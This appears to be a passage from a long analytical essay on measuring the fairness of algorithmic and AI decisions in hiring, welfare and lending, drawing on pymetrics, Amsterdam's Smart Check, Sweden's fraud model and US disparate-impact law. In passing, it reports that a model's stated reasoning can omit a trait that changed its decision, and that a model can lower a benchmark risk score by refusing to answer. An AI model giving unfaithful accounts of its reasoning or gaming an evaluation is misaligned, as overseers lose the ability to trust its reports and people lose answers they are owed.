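*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers. All the employers used pymetrics, a vendor that scored applicants on how they played online games and declined to recommend 42% of them on average. Ten percent of people who applied to four positions received no recommendation, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. Both rates were higher than independent decisions would produce. In an earlier experiment at 108 large US firms without a common vendor, applicants were rejected everywhere they applied about as often as chance predicts.

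The rejected applicants could have been recommended for other positions. When the researchers had pymetrics score 939 people with 495 of its models, at least 52 models recommended each person. But in a simulation of more realistic applications, people had to apply to 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

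These models reused an applicant's game results for up to 330 days. A language model reads a new CV each time, so its decisions could be less correlated, although they could be more correlated if thousands of employers type similar requests into the same assistant.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) quotes a warning that shared algorithms could "reinscribe social hierarchy", but cautions against accepting it based on a quick analogy with farming. Applicants who are refused everywhere may have nothing in common except how they play the games used to assess them. To connect a measure of these refusals with subordination, an evaluator has to break it down by group, but about 60% of the applicants in the pymetrics data had no recorded race.

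Combining results across positions can also hide adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues found that, across all positions, the recommendation rate for Black applicants was 90% of the rate for white applicants, which passes the four-fifths rule. When they examined each position separately, they found adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6% of positions. Those positions had received 26% of Black applicants' applications.

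To apply this measure across hiring, lending and benefits, a research group could recruit a few thousand volunteers and ask them to share every decision they receive over two years. The group would then check whether lenders and agencies also refuse the people whom employers reject.

### Reasons and appeals

An assistant can harm people without changing approval rates. One such harm is stigma, which Fredman includes among her dimensions of inequality, and an evaluator can look for it in the notes the assistant writes. Wallach and colleagues discuss a similar task, measuring text that demeans social groups. They suggest defining such text by specific patterns, such as comparing a group to animals or to a disease, and adding up how often each pattern occurs.

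For benefits files, one pattern might be an accusation of dishonesty that nothing in the file supports. Suppose annotators find 30 of these per 1,000 files from disabled claimants and 12 per 1,000 from everyone else. Disabled claimants then face baseless accusations at two and a half times the rate of other claimants, even if the agency pays both groups correctly. Annotators need a list of patterns to look for, and developers may miss some. Wallach and colleagues imagine disabled reviewers noticing that a list of demeaning patterns omits calling disabled people "inspirational", which a developer could easily take for praise.

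Karvonen and Marks found that a model's reasoning can leave out a trait that changed its decision, so notes that don't mention such a trait are weak evidence of fair treatment.

Appeals can undo an error, but only for people who use them. Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 50 eligible claimants in each of two groups, A and B. In A, 60% appeal, and in B, 20% do. If 80% of appeals succeed in both groups, 26 people in A and 42 in B are still left without their money. An error rate calculated on the day of the decision would be the same for both groups.

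An evaluator must recheck a sample of refusals to find the wrongful ones, because people who never appeal leave no record of the mistake. She should also count how many refused claimants received a reason specific enough to challenge, since few appeals could mean either that the agency rarely errs or that claimants can't understand its letters.

### Weights chosen in advance

Combining several harms into one score requires weights, and the benchmark *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) is unusually open about this. *SHARP* gave 11 language models 901 prompts on socially sensitive subjects and had three models judge the answers for bias, fairness, ethics and epistemic reliability (roughly, whether an answer is sound and honest about uncertainty). Part of the fairness score depends on whether an answer ranks groups or systematically devalues some of them.

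The bias score initially gives a weight of 0.35 to the share of social categories affected and 0.65 to the severity of the bias. Suppose one answer shows mild bias in eight of ten categories, with a severity of 0.2, and another shows severe bias in one category, with a severity of 0.7. They score 0.41 and 0.49, so the second ranks as worse. With the weights reversed, they score 0.59 and 0.31, so the first ranks as worse. The ranking changes when the weight on the share of categories rises above about 0.42.

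Abhishek and colleagues fixed the weights before running the test and describe them as a normative judgement on which others could reasonably differ. Fixing the weights early prevents an evaluator from adjusting them after seeing which model is ahead, but it gives no reason to prefer 0.35 to 0.45.

In SHARP's results, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had nearly the same average risk, 0.46 and 0.45, but on the worst 5% of prompts they scored 3.50 and 3.78. For an assistant that handles a million people's files, the worst 5% is 50,000 people. But SHARP scores each answer separately and doesn't measure how groups fare across many decisions, so it would miss the career-break pattern in the 400 CVs. A model can also lower its risk score by refusing to answer.

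### Objections

MacKinnon's complaint about counting noses applies to most of these measures, and Green expects any formula to distort the idea of hierarchy. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) objects that the statistical properties of algorithms are at best loosely connected to what happens to people. This objection is stronger against selection rates and error rates than against measures of the harm caused by a refusal or the money still missing after an appeal, because those measure what happens to people.

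None of these numbers measures the hierarchy itself, though. B would lose the same $760,000 if its members were people whose surnames come late in the alphabet and who happened to have poor alternatives. Researchers who study class through income accept a similar limit and still learn a good deal.

A more practical worry is that an evaluator can choose weights to reach the verdict she wants. Publishing the weight at which the verdict would change makes this harder. In the lending example, a critic may reject the claim that refusal harms people in B twice as much. If he accepts that it harms them at least as much, and that all refusals count, he still has to agree that B loses more. Formal metrics leave room for manipulation too. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* warns that, by choosing the metric, companies can influence whether an audit detects discrimination.

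Differences in selection rates are harder to measure in small groups. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, of whom half are women, 10% are Black and 8% are disabled, and these traits are unrelated. Four applicants will be disabled Black women, so a single decision will change their selection rate by 25 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between selection rates of 20% and 15%, an evaluator needs about 900 people in each group. If she runs 40 independent tests at the 5% significance level, an unbiased system has an 87% chance of failing at least one.

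Paired tests help because the tester can create as many files as she needs for any combination of traits. For real decisions, *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* recommends testing a group alone when convincing evidence already suggests bias against it, and otherwise combining the results. Testing the group alone stops noise from other groups from hiding the pattern, and it makes prior knowledge of a hierarchy statistically useful.

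People also change their behaviour when someone scores them. Jacobs and Wallach report that teacher ratings led schools to manipulate their scores and teachers to "teach to the test". A lender that has to reduce refusals in B could approve loans that will fail, or have its chatbot discourage weak applicants before they apply. To detect this, an evaluator can pair each target with other measures, in this case defaults and the number of people who begin an application. A determined company could manipulate those as well, but hiding the manipulation would take more work.

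### An index, a panel or a diagnosis first

Suppose the lender replaces its model with the perfect predictor. It now refuses 200 people in A and 400 in B, and nobody defaults. With each refusal counted as a loss of $1,000 in A and $2,000 in B, and each default as a loss of $4,000, A's losses fall from $400,000 to $200,000 and B's fall from $1,080,000 to $800,000. Two indexes that use these same data and weights can still lead to opposite decisions. The ratio of B's losses to A's rises from 2.7 to 4, so a developer using a ratio index would reject the new model. The difference falls from $680,000 to $600,000, so a developer using a difference index would adopt it.

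A panel of separate indicators would show that 20 more people in B are refused and 80 fewer default, without anyone having to decide how many refusals equal a default. A claimants' group can look up the figure it cares about. But a developer still has to choose a model, and it can publicize whichever number is most flattering. Seven measures for ten groups would also produce 70 numbers, some of which would look alarming by chance.

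The third option is to diagnose the hierarchy, then choose formal metrics based on that diagnosis. Before testing anything, the evaluator writes down the evidence that B ranks low in this credit market and how lending helps keep it there. Suppose she finds that people in B can't build savings because they fall into expensive debt, either after a refusal or through default. She would then track refusals and defaults in B, and decide in advance how to interpret them. The number of people in B who are refused or default falls from 460 to 400 under the new model, so she would favour that model.

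The evaluator might choose differently if other lenders counted any past refusal against an applicant, because the 20 additional refusals could then do more lasting damage than the defaults they prevented. The evaluator would need evidence about how those lenders behave, which a critic could check.

This design best meets the demand for reproducible numbers, because two teams with the same written diagnosis and the same files should get the same counts. They may still disagree about the diagnosis, but they will know that is the source of their disagreement. The design also keeps the judgement about hierarchy outside the formula, as Green wants, though he would object if the developer stopped at measurement and never considered reform.

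An evaluator who relies on the diagnosis alone won't look for harm to groups it left out. Wallach and colleagues warn that selecting some groups for measurement gives others a lower priority and may reinforce existing inequities. The evaluator should therefore keep comparing selection rates and error rates for every group she has data on, and investigate unexpected gaps before the next round of testing. She should also set a date for revising the diagnosis, since a group's position in a market can change.

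An index is still useful for comparing successive versions of one model on the same loan files, provided the developer publishes the index's weights and every component.

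## Whether tests before release predict effects on subordinated groups

An index of harm requires facts about what happens after a decision, such as whether a refused borrower found another loan. A developer has none of these facts when it releases a new model. It has test results, mostly from invented files, and has to infer from them how the model will affect people when offices it can't observe use it.

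Researchers can check such inferences against the records of systems already in use. The fullest records come from statistical systems that employers and agencies adopted years before AI assistants. These records show how a system can pass its tests and then treat groups unequally, and most of the causes don't depend on the kind of model. However, the records are a poor guide to which groups an assistant will favour.

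### A hiring tool that passed its audits

Bommasani and colleagues studied pymetrics, a vendor that tried to remove bias in advance. For each position, pymetrics trained a conventional classifier, not a language model. It used the game results of at least 50 of the employer's current staff as examples of good candidates and compared them with random profiles from its database. In a study that pymetrics paid for, outside researchers inspected seven models and found that the training procedure constrained them to avoid adverse impact, the US term for a large and statistically significant gap in selection rates.

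The company's researchers later found no gap in the overall results large enough to count as a warning sign under US guidelines. Bommasani and colleagues found the same when they pooled all applications from December 2018 to December 2022. The models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. These rates satisfy the guidelines' four-fifths rule, since each is at least four-fifths of the highest.

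The adverse impact on Black applicants in about one position in ten, described earlier, appeared only when the researchers tested each position separately. They excluded positions with fewer than 30 applicants who had reported their race, and corrected for the number of tests. Nearly 31% of Black applicants had applied to at least one position with adverse impact on their group. About 5% of positions had an adverse impact on Asian applicants. If every group applying to the positions with adverse impact had been recommended at the rate of the most successful group, about 11,500 more applications from Black candidates and 29,300 more from Asian candidates would have gone forward.

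Adverse impact on Black applicants also varied by role, appearing in 17% of positions in computing and mathematics, 15% in management and 3% in sales, although each figure comes from fewer than 70 positions.

Pooling can hide such gaps when a model's preferences differ by job, because the averages then look balanced. In Dunham (2026), *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, describes a model that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs, and says they found roughly this pattern. Pooling can also hide a gap when the groups apply for different jobs. The table gives an invented example of each.

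| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Black rate ÷ white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Opposite biases** | | | |
| Warehouse | 350 of 500 | 300 of 500 | 1.17 |
| Finance | 200 of 500 | 300 of 500 | 0.67 |
| Pooled | 550 of 1,000 | 600 of 1,000 | 0.92 |
| **Different applications** | | | |
| Warehouse | 540 of 900 | 240 of 300 | 0.75 |
| Finance | 30 of 100 | 280 of 700 | 0.75 |
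| Pooled | 570 of 1,000 | 520 of 1,000 | 1.10 |

In the second example, both jobs fail the four-fifths rule, yet the pooled figures favour Black applicants because most of them applied for the job that accepts more people. Separating the jobs reveals a gap, unlike at Berkeley, where separating the departments made one disappear. Grouping similar jobs doesn't reliably solve the problem. When Bommasani and colleagues combined positions by occupation, the gaps fell below the warning level everywhere except in architecture and engineering.

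New York City requires employers to have automated hiring tools audited for bias every year. The city's worked example seems to combine data from different employers, whereas Bommasani and colleagues want auditors to report results for each position separately.

Their data shows that correcting each model beforehand and checking the total afterwards were not enough. It doesn't show whom the employers finally hired, or whether the rejected applicants would have done the jobs well, so it can't establish that a fairer model was available.

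The developer of an AI assistant has less information than pymetrics had, because one general model serves every position and the developer may never learn what the positions are. To avoid the pooling error in its own tests, the developer should publish paired-test results by occupation. An average gap of zero across thousands of job adverts could hide a preference for women as care workers and for men as electricians.

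### What happens around the software

Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, followed candidates through a whole hiring process. Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, finds candidates for employers by searching TalentClue, a commercial platform. An analyst turns each vacancy into search terms, the platform returns a list of profiles, and the analyst picks a shortlist for the employer. The vendor hasn't disclosed how TalentClue matches or ranks people, even to the agency. The study's records end in September 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

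Across about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies, men and women did equally well overall, but in jobs with mid-range salaries, women's shortlisting rate was only 79% of men's. Non-binary candidates were shortlisted less than a third as often as men, though the data included only 285 of them. Nobody aged 55 or over appears in the records, although this age group makes up nearly 16% of the city's labour force. Their absence suggests a rule excluding them or a fault in the records, and a test of the platform on invented profiles wouldn't have revealed it.

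The gap between men and women in shortlisting also narrowed from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so a test result from 2017 would have been badly out of date by 2022. Galdón-Clavell works for Eticas, which carries out audits, so she has an interest in recommending broader and more frequent audits, but her figures support the recommendation.

Nobody could trace most of the disparities to their source because the agency lacked the necessary information. Analysts kept no record of why they chose particular search terms or candidates. The agency didn't know whom the search had left out, and it didn't systematically collect information on what happened after it sent an employer a shortlist.

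### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Dutch officials had strong reasons to test a benefits system carefully. In 2019 the public learned that the national government had used an algorithm to build risk profiles of parents claiming childcare benefits. Over six years, the government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The accusations put families in debt and pushed some into poverty, and the government resigned in 2021, as Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) recounts.

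Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to replace the caseworker who decides which welfare applications need investigation. Dutch investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, and more than half of Amsterdam's investigations of applications found nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated.

Smart Check was an "explainable boosting machine", a statistical model whose workings staff can inspect, not a language model. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, but not gender, nationality or age.

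Amsterdam still had to decide what fairness meant. The following table uses the original model's results from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
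| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Officials chose to equalise the false positive share, in the second row, because they wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By the measure in the last row, the original model was harder on Dutch applicants, because flags on them were more likely to be wrong.

Even when two groups have the same false positive share, applicants who needed no investigation can be flagged more often in one group than in the other, which is not obvious from the measure's name. In these figures, about 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants needed no investigation. If the city had lowered the non-Dutch false positive share to 13.7%, matching the Dutch one, the model would still have flagged about 34% of the non-Dutch applicants who needed no investigation, compared with 26% of the Dutch ones.

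The city first tried the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, without any consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The developers then gave less weight in the training data to past cases in which non-Western nationals had needed investigating and more to cases in which they hadn't, and did the reverse for Western nationals. This almost eliminated the gap. The city's Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, stated that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics.

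In 2023 the city ran a pilot on nearly 1,600 live applications, and the bias reversed. The model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than other applicants, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also increased the number of investigations and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed one.

The training data is part of the explanation. More than half of its cases had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of claimants. A threshold that suits the training data will therefore flag too many claimants. Lighthouse Reports found the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

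Chance may have played a part. Suppose the pilot covered 800 women and 800 men, and the model wrongly flagged 88 women and 72 men, or 22% more women than men. A gap at least that large would arise by chance nearly one time in five. If the model wrongly flagged twice as many people of each sex, the probability would fall to about one in twenty. A short pilot can therefore correct a misleading test but still leave the size of a bias in doubt.

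The project's staff wanted perhaps another year to refine the model, but they could not say definitely that it wasn't discriminating. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with so much bias.

But the city had also measured its caseworkers' errors, and the caseworkers too were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. When the pilot stopped, applicants went back to being screened by caseworkers. The model had fully replaced that screening during the pilot, so the city couldn't make the comparison it most needed, between the model and the caseworkers on the same applications.

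Two other problems had been visible earlier. Full-time parents were already more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and reweighting by nationality widened that gap. The city hadn't checked for it. The Participation Council, a committee that includes benefit recipients, had also asked for the experiment to end in March 2022. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. That objection concerns whether to score people at all, so equalising errors between groups doesn't answer it.

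### Sweden's random sample

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency had a random sample of cases to compare with the ones its model selected, which most deployers lack. The agency introduced the machine learning model in 2013 to select people for investigation from among parents who had claimed payments for days off work with a sick child. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* analyses data on cases from 2017, including 5,082 that the model selected and 1,047 chosen at random.

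An evaluator can use the random cases to estimate how often each group makes mistakes without relying on the model's selections. Women made mistakes no more often than men, yet the model was over 1.5 times as likely to select them. Among people who had made no mistake, those with a foreign background were 2.4 times as likely to be flagged as those with a Swedish background. Sweden's social insurance inspectorate had examined the same data in 2018 and concluded that the model "in its current design does not pass for equal treatment", but the agency rejected that conclusion.

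The agency later designed its own fairness test. A group fails the first step only if its share of the model's selections is at least double or at most half its share of the random sample, or differs from it by more than 30 percentage points. Women could make up 60% of the random sample and 79% of the people selected, and the model would pass. When Lighthouse Reports applied the test to the 2017 data, only university graduates failed the first step, because the model selected so few of them. Every group passed the second step, so the agency could have kept using the model unchanged.

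No authority ruled on whether the model was lawful. Sweden's data protection authority (IMY) opened an investigation in June 2025, but the agency had withdrawn the model by the time it replied. IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025) closed the case for that reason.

According to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model*, the agency said it had suspended the model to assess its compliance with the EU's new AI rules. The agency had no plans to resume using it, partly because it now receives absence data from employers. Those data could be a better safeguard than any adjustment of the model, because a check against an employer's records depends on whether the parent was at work that day, not on how closely she resembles people who made mistakes in the past.

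Agencies that use language models could use random sampling too. Michigan's case reader for food-aid applications runs on a platform that offers such models. Caseworkers could recheck a few hundred randomly chosen files each month, including those in which the software found nothing wrong. They would need to keep doing this because a developer's update can change a model's behaviour even when the agency's rules stay the same.

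### When a fair rule lowers credit scores

In the welfare cases, the tests missed a disparity. A lender's fairness rule can work exactly as designed and still leave the group it was meant to help worse off.

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, analysed this possibility mathematically. In their model, a bank uses credit scores to decide who gets a loan. A borrower who repays gains points, and one who defaults loses points. If r is her chance of repaying, her expected change in score is

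r × (points gained by repaying) − (1 − r) × (points lost by defaulting).

Adding this up for everyone approved and dividing by the size of the group gives the change in the group's average score. Liu and colleagues compare three banks: one that only maximises profit, one that must also approve both groups at the same rate, and one that must approve the same share of repayers in each group.

Suppose repaying adds 50 points to a borrower's score and defaulting removes 100. A loan then raises her expected score if her chance of repaying is above two-thirds. The lender in the earlier example earns $1,000 on a good loan and loses $3,000 on a bad one, so it requires a 75% chance of repayment. Of 1,000 applicants in group B, 300 have a 90% chance of repaying, 200 have a 70% chance and 500 have a 30% chance. The lender first approves the applicants who are most likely to repay.

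| Applicants in B approved | Expected defaults | Change in B's average score |
|---|---|---|
| 300 (maximum profit) | 30 | +10.5 |
| 500 | 90 | +11.5 |
| 600 | 160 | +6.0 |
| 700 | 230 | +0.5 |
| 800 | 300 | −5.0 |

If the lender approves half of group A and has to match that rate in B, it approves 500 people in B, whose average score rises slightly more than it would have done without the rule. If it approves 80% of A, the same rule produces 270 extra defaults in B and lowers B's average score. (This assumes that B is a small share of the lender's customers. Otherwise the lender might match the rates partly by refusing more people in A.)

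Requiring equal approval rates among repayers is often more cautious, but it can lead a profit-maximising lender to approve fewer people in B if that lender already approves a larger share of repayers in B than in A. Liu and colleagues conclude that neither rule is better for the disadvantaged group in every case.

They also prove that maximising profit never lowers a group's average score, provided a loan needs a higher chance of repayment to be worthwhile for the lender than for the borrower. This assurance is modest, because the lender in the example turns away 200 people whose scores a loan would probably raise. If the lender underestimates how reliably people in B repay, it lends them even less, and an equal-rate rule is more likely to help them.

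Liu and colleagues instead suggest choosing the approvals that raise B's score the most, subject to a limit on the bank's lost profit. In the example, that means approving 500 people. The additional 200 loans lose the bank an average of $200 each, or $40,000 in total.

Liu and colleagues offer a theory about scoring rules and did not test a deployed system or a language model. Their model follows applicants through only one round of lending and assumes that a refusal leaves a score unchanged. But a refused applicant may borrow elsewhere at a higher rate and default on that loan, which could lower their score. Liu and colleagues explain how to add such effects to the model, but someone would have to measure them.

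Later work hasn't removed the need for this information. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents a training method that limits the probability of producing a model with unfair long-term effects, but the method can find a fair model only if one exists and there is enough data to identify it.

### Who holds the data

No single organisation has everything an evaluator needs. The usual division is roughly as follows.

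| | Usually has | Usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model and its test results | Decisions, group membership and later outcomes |
| Employer or lender | Applications, decisions and results for the people it accepted | What happened to the people it refused |
| Benefits agency | Claims, payments and appeals | Eligible people who never applied |
| National statistics office | Surveys or records of jobs and incomes | Which system assessed whom |
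| Applicant | Her own experience with every employer, lender and agency | The reasons for decisions and other people's results |

A vendor that serves many employers can know more about applicants than any single employer does. The pymetrics data could show that several companies had rejected the same person, but only because the vendor kept a common identifier for each applicant.

Records of group membership are often missing even where decisions are well documented. Employers decided whether pymetrics could collect demographic data, and Bommasani and colleagues excluded any position where fewer than 30 applicants reported their race. They think that, as a result, they probably undercounted the positions with adverse impact. In Barcelona, 24% of records did not list a gender.

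Privacy rules can also make bias harder to measure. Amsterdam kept nationality and gender out of Smart Check's inputs, but it needed both to test the model for bias. European data protection law then prevented it from giving reporters the applicants' records. The Swedish data came in separate files for gender, income, education and foreign background, which nobody could link. This protected the parents' identities, but it also prevented anyone from checking whether the model treated women with a foreign background worse than other women.

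Uncertainty about the rules can discourage agencies from checking for discrimination. The Swedish National Audit Office examined seven Swedish agencies, including the Social Insurance Agency, and found that the state's efforts to counteract ethnic discrimination in decisions about individuals were not effective. The government replied that doubts about which methods agencies could use to map the risk had partly held them back.

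Some agencies check for disparities but don't volunteer the results. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions assessed a machine learning system that helps select benefit payments for fraud checks, and found statistically significant disparities for every protected characteristic it analysed. According to Computer Weekly, the assessment became public through a freedom of information request. In France, a coalition suing the family benefits agency reports that it obtained a 2025 internal study acknowledging that the agency's scoring algorithm had discriminatory effects. The trade union Solidaires published this account, which comes from one side of a court case.

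### Getting outcomes without handing over files

To protect privacy, the reporters wrote the tests and Amsterdam ran them on the real records, releasing only totals. In *The Limits of Ethical AI*, Lighthouse Reports says it believes this was the first arrangement of its kind. The process was slow, and the reporters had to trust the city not to invent the numbers. The city also failed to reproduce some of its own earlier results exactly. An independent auditor could remove much of the doubt by checking a sample of the records on the agency's premises.

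A developer could use the same method by sending each deployer a small program that counts recommendations and final decisions by group and position, then collecting the totals. Deployers would have to leave very small groups out of these totals, since reporting that an employer rejected its only blind applicant would identify her. The developer could still get combined totals for small groups if a trusted intermediary first added up the counts from different deployers.

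Measuring how a decision affected people takes more than counting decisions. A researcher has to follow those people afterwards and compare them with others who were nearly the same but got a different decision. Cut-off scores make this easier. Smart Check sent applicants for investigation if they scored above 0.56, so those just above and just below that score were probably alike in most respects. If those just above it had fallen behind on their rent more often six months later, the investigations would be the likely cause. With a hiring assistant that shortlists twenty people, a researcher could compare those ranked twentieth and twenty-first across several thousand vacancies.

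Doing this separately for each group would show whether the same refusal harms members of one group more than another, a fact missing from several earlier disputes. But the method measures the effect only on people near the cutoff, and those who are struggling most may be the least likely to answer a survey. Linking decisions to tax or employment records, where the law permits it, would avoid the survey problem.

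Public surveys could measure effects that no deployer can see. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that US agencies use the Current Population Survey, a regular household survey, to monitor unemployment and the length of job searches where they can't link applicants' records across employers. This measure would be imprecise, because searches can lengthen for many reasons, but it would include people who had given up applying.

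Vendors have little reason to volunteer data that could embarrass them. Under its agreement with the researchers, pymetrics could not edit or veto their findings. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their results will discourage other vendors from making similar agreements. They suggest that lawmakers consider requiring vendors to give researchers access, as the EU already does for very large online platforms.

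### Judging a developer by effects it can't see

Developers can reasonably object that nobody should judge them by effects they do not see or control. At pymetrics, an employer influenced its model by choosing which staff to use as examples of good employees. In Barcelona, a disparity could come from the vacancy, the search terms, the platform, the analyst or the employer. Blaming the software's maker for the whole effect would often be wrong, and it might lead developers to withdraw from hiring and benefits, leaving the decisions to caseworkers whose errors nobody counts.

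This is a good reason not to blame the developer for every disparity in a deployer's figures, but it does less to justify the developer not asking for those figures. The developer's access to them depends partly on its own contracts, which could require deployers to report totals. The developer also has more control than any single deployer over a fault that recurs across hundreds of deployers.

It would be fairer to judge developers on how well their tests predict effects after release and on what they do when a prediction fails. Suppose a developer publishes paired test results before release showing that a new model shortlists disabled applicants for warehouse jobs one percentage point less often than equally qualified applicants without disabilities. A year later, totals from 40 employers show a gap of six points.

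The developer can then repeat the paired test using the job descriptions and instructions that those employers wrote, which contain no applicant's data. If the six-point gap appears, the original test was unrealistic, and the developer should fix both the test and the model. If it doesn't, the cause may be a lifting requirement, something else in the applicants' CVs or the way recruiters used the rankings. The employers would have to investigate these possible causes, and the developer could tell them where to start.

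## Whether the law permits such metrics, and who may choose the groups

Whether the law allows a developer to ask employers for totals by group, and to repair its model because of them, depends on the country and on what the developer does with the figures.

In the career-break example, the assistant longlists 56 of 200 men and 44 of 200 women. The employer could only count these outcomes. It could also look for a model that predicts job performance equally well but gives less weight to career breaks. Suppose it finds one that longlists 52 men and 48 women. If it adopts this model, it still applies one rule to everybody, although it chose the rule partly for its effect on women. Or it could keep the first model and add points to every woman's score, but then a man and a woman with the same CV would get different scores.

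Legal systems generally let employers count outcomes by group but tightly limit giving extra points to members of a group. They differ more over choosing a model because of its effect on a group, which is one of the main uses of a harm metric.

### The US government's case against disparate impact

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the main US law on job discrimination. The Supreme Court interpreted it to cover disparate impact in *Griggs* in 1971, and Congress added disparate impact to the text in 1991. An applicant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity". If it does, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with a smaller disparity.

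In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) reports that the order directed the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and other agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department announced that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines violate the Constitution. The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, gives the full argument in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026).

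They start from the premise that the Constitution guarantees equal treatment, not equal results. Nearly every job requirement screens out some groups more than others, so an employer that fears a lawsuit over unequal results has a reason to use race to even them out. Their example is New Haven, Connecticut, which discarded the results of a promotion exam after white firefighters did better than others. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this violated Title VII's ban on disparate treatment. The Office concludes that the government can't pressure employers into racial decisions that it couldn't lawfully make itself.

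The Office would keep disparate impact only as a way to uncover practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination. An employer would only need to show that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose. The applicant would have to prove that the practice, rather than some outside cause, produced the disparity, and identify an alternative that works equally well, taking cost into account.

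Under this reading, the employer in the career-break example could probably defend its first model by arguing that continuous experience is reasonable to want. The Office even lists high-school graduation requirements among the practices that courts should presume to be job-related, although the Court struck down a diploma requirement in *Griggs*.

The Office also rejects some law professors' view that disparate impact protects only minorities. It relies on *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), in which the Supreme Court refused to hold majority-group plaintiffs to a higher standard. The Office admits that *Ames* was about disparate treatment but thinks the reasoning also applies to disparate impact. If it does, a US court would treat a gap that disadvantages men the same as an equal gap that disadvantages women, whatever the evidence about hierarchy.

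### How far the opinion reaches

The opinion binds only the EEOC and is neither a court ruling nor a change in legislation, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green. Title VII still contains its 1991 text. The Office left age discrimination aside because age doesn't raise the same constitutional problem. Applicants can still bring their own disparate-impact claims, and state-law claims survive, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). But rejected applicants can expect little help from the EEOC, which used to bring such cases. In July the EEOC also rescinded its guidance on affirmative action, which the Office had criticised, according to a list of posts beside Sullivan & Cromwell's *DOJ Issues Opinion on Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026).

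Critics have a strong answer in the statute. Congress set the test as business *necessity*, which the Office reads as convenience or helpfulness. In *Griggs*, the Court ruled against the employer even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. The Office doubts this finding because the company had rigidly segregated its jobs by race. The Office may be right, but the Court didn't base its decision on that doubt. Much of the constitutional argument also comes from Justice Scalia's concurrence in *Ricci*, which no other justice joined.

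The Office also has more recent support from *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court limited a voting-rights provision about discriminatory results to cases that strongly suggest intent. The justices could limit Title VII in the same way, so a company that designs its metrics around today's case law may have to change them.

### What an employer may do with the figures

Counting outcomes remains lawful. The Office accepts statistics as one kind of evidence of intentional discrimination, and producing those statistics requires counting outcomes. But it complains that the EEOC's guidelines push employers to analyse nearly everything by race.

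The Office's position on choosing a model is harder to follow, because an employer that has seen both models' results could face an accusation whichever it picks. The Office states that even a race-neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance, and it cites a case that extends this reasoning to sex. An employer that switches to the second model because it longlists more women could therefore face a complaint from the men who lost places. But the Office also regards refusing an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparity as a sign of hidden discrimination.

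In *Ricci*, the Court said that Title VII doesn't stop an employer from considering, before it gives a test, how to design one that is fair to people of every race. New Haven's mistake was to throw out results that candidates had already earned. A developer that compares two models before release, or an employer that does so before it advertises a job, is closer to designing an exam, which *Ricci* allows, than to discarding its results. Courts haven't settled how this applies to AI models.

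Repairing a gap found in a paired test carries less legal risk than using a harm index that counts each loss in one racial group twice. If a model marks down CVs with Black-sounding or white-sounding names, removing the penalty brings it closer to equal treatment, and no applicant has a right to keep an advantage based on a name. But a plaintiff could use the index's published weights to argue that the company chose its model for racial reasons. A US company could avoid some of this risk by weighting losses by what happened to each person, such as months without work, and reporting the totals by group.

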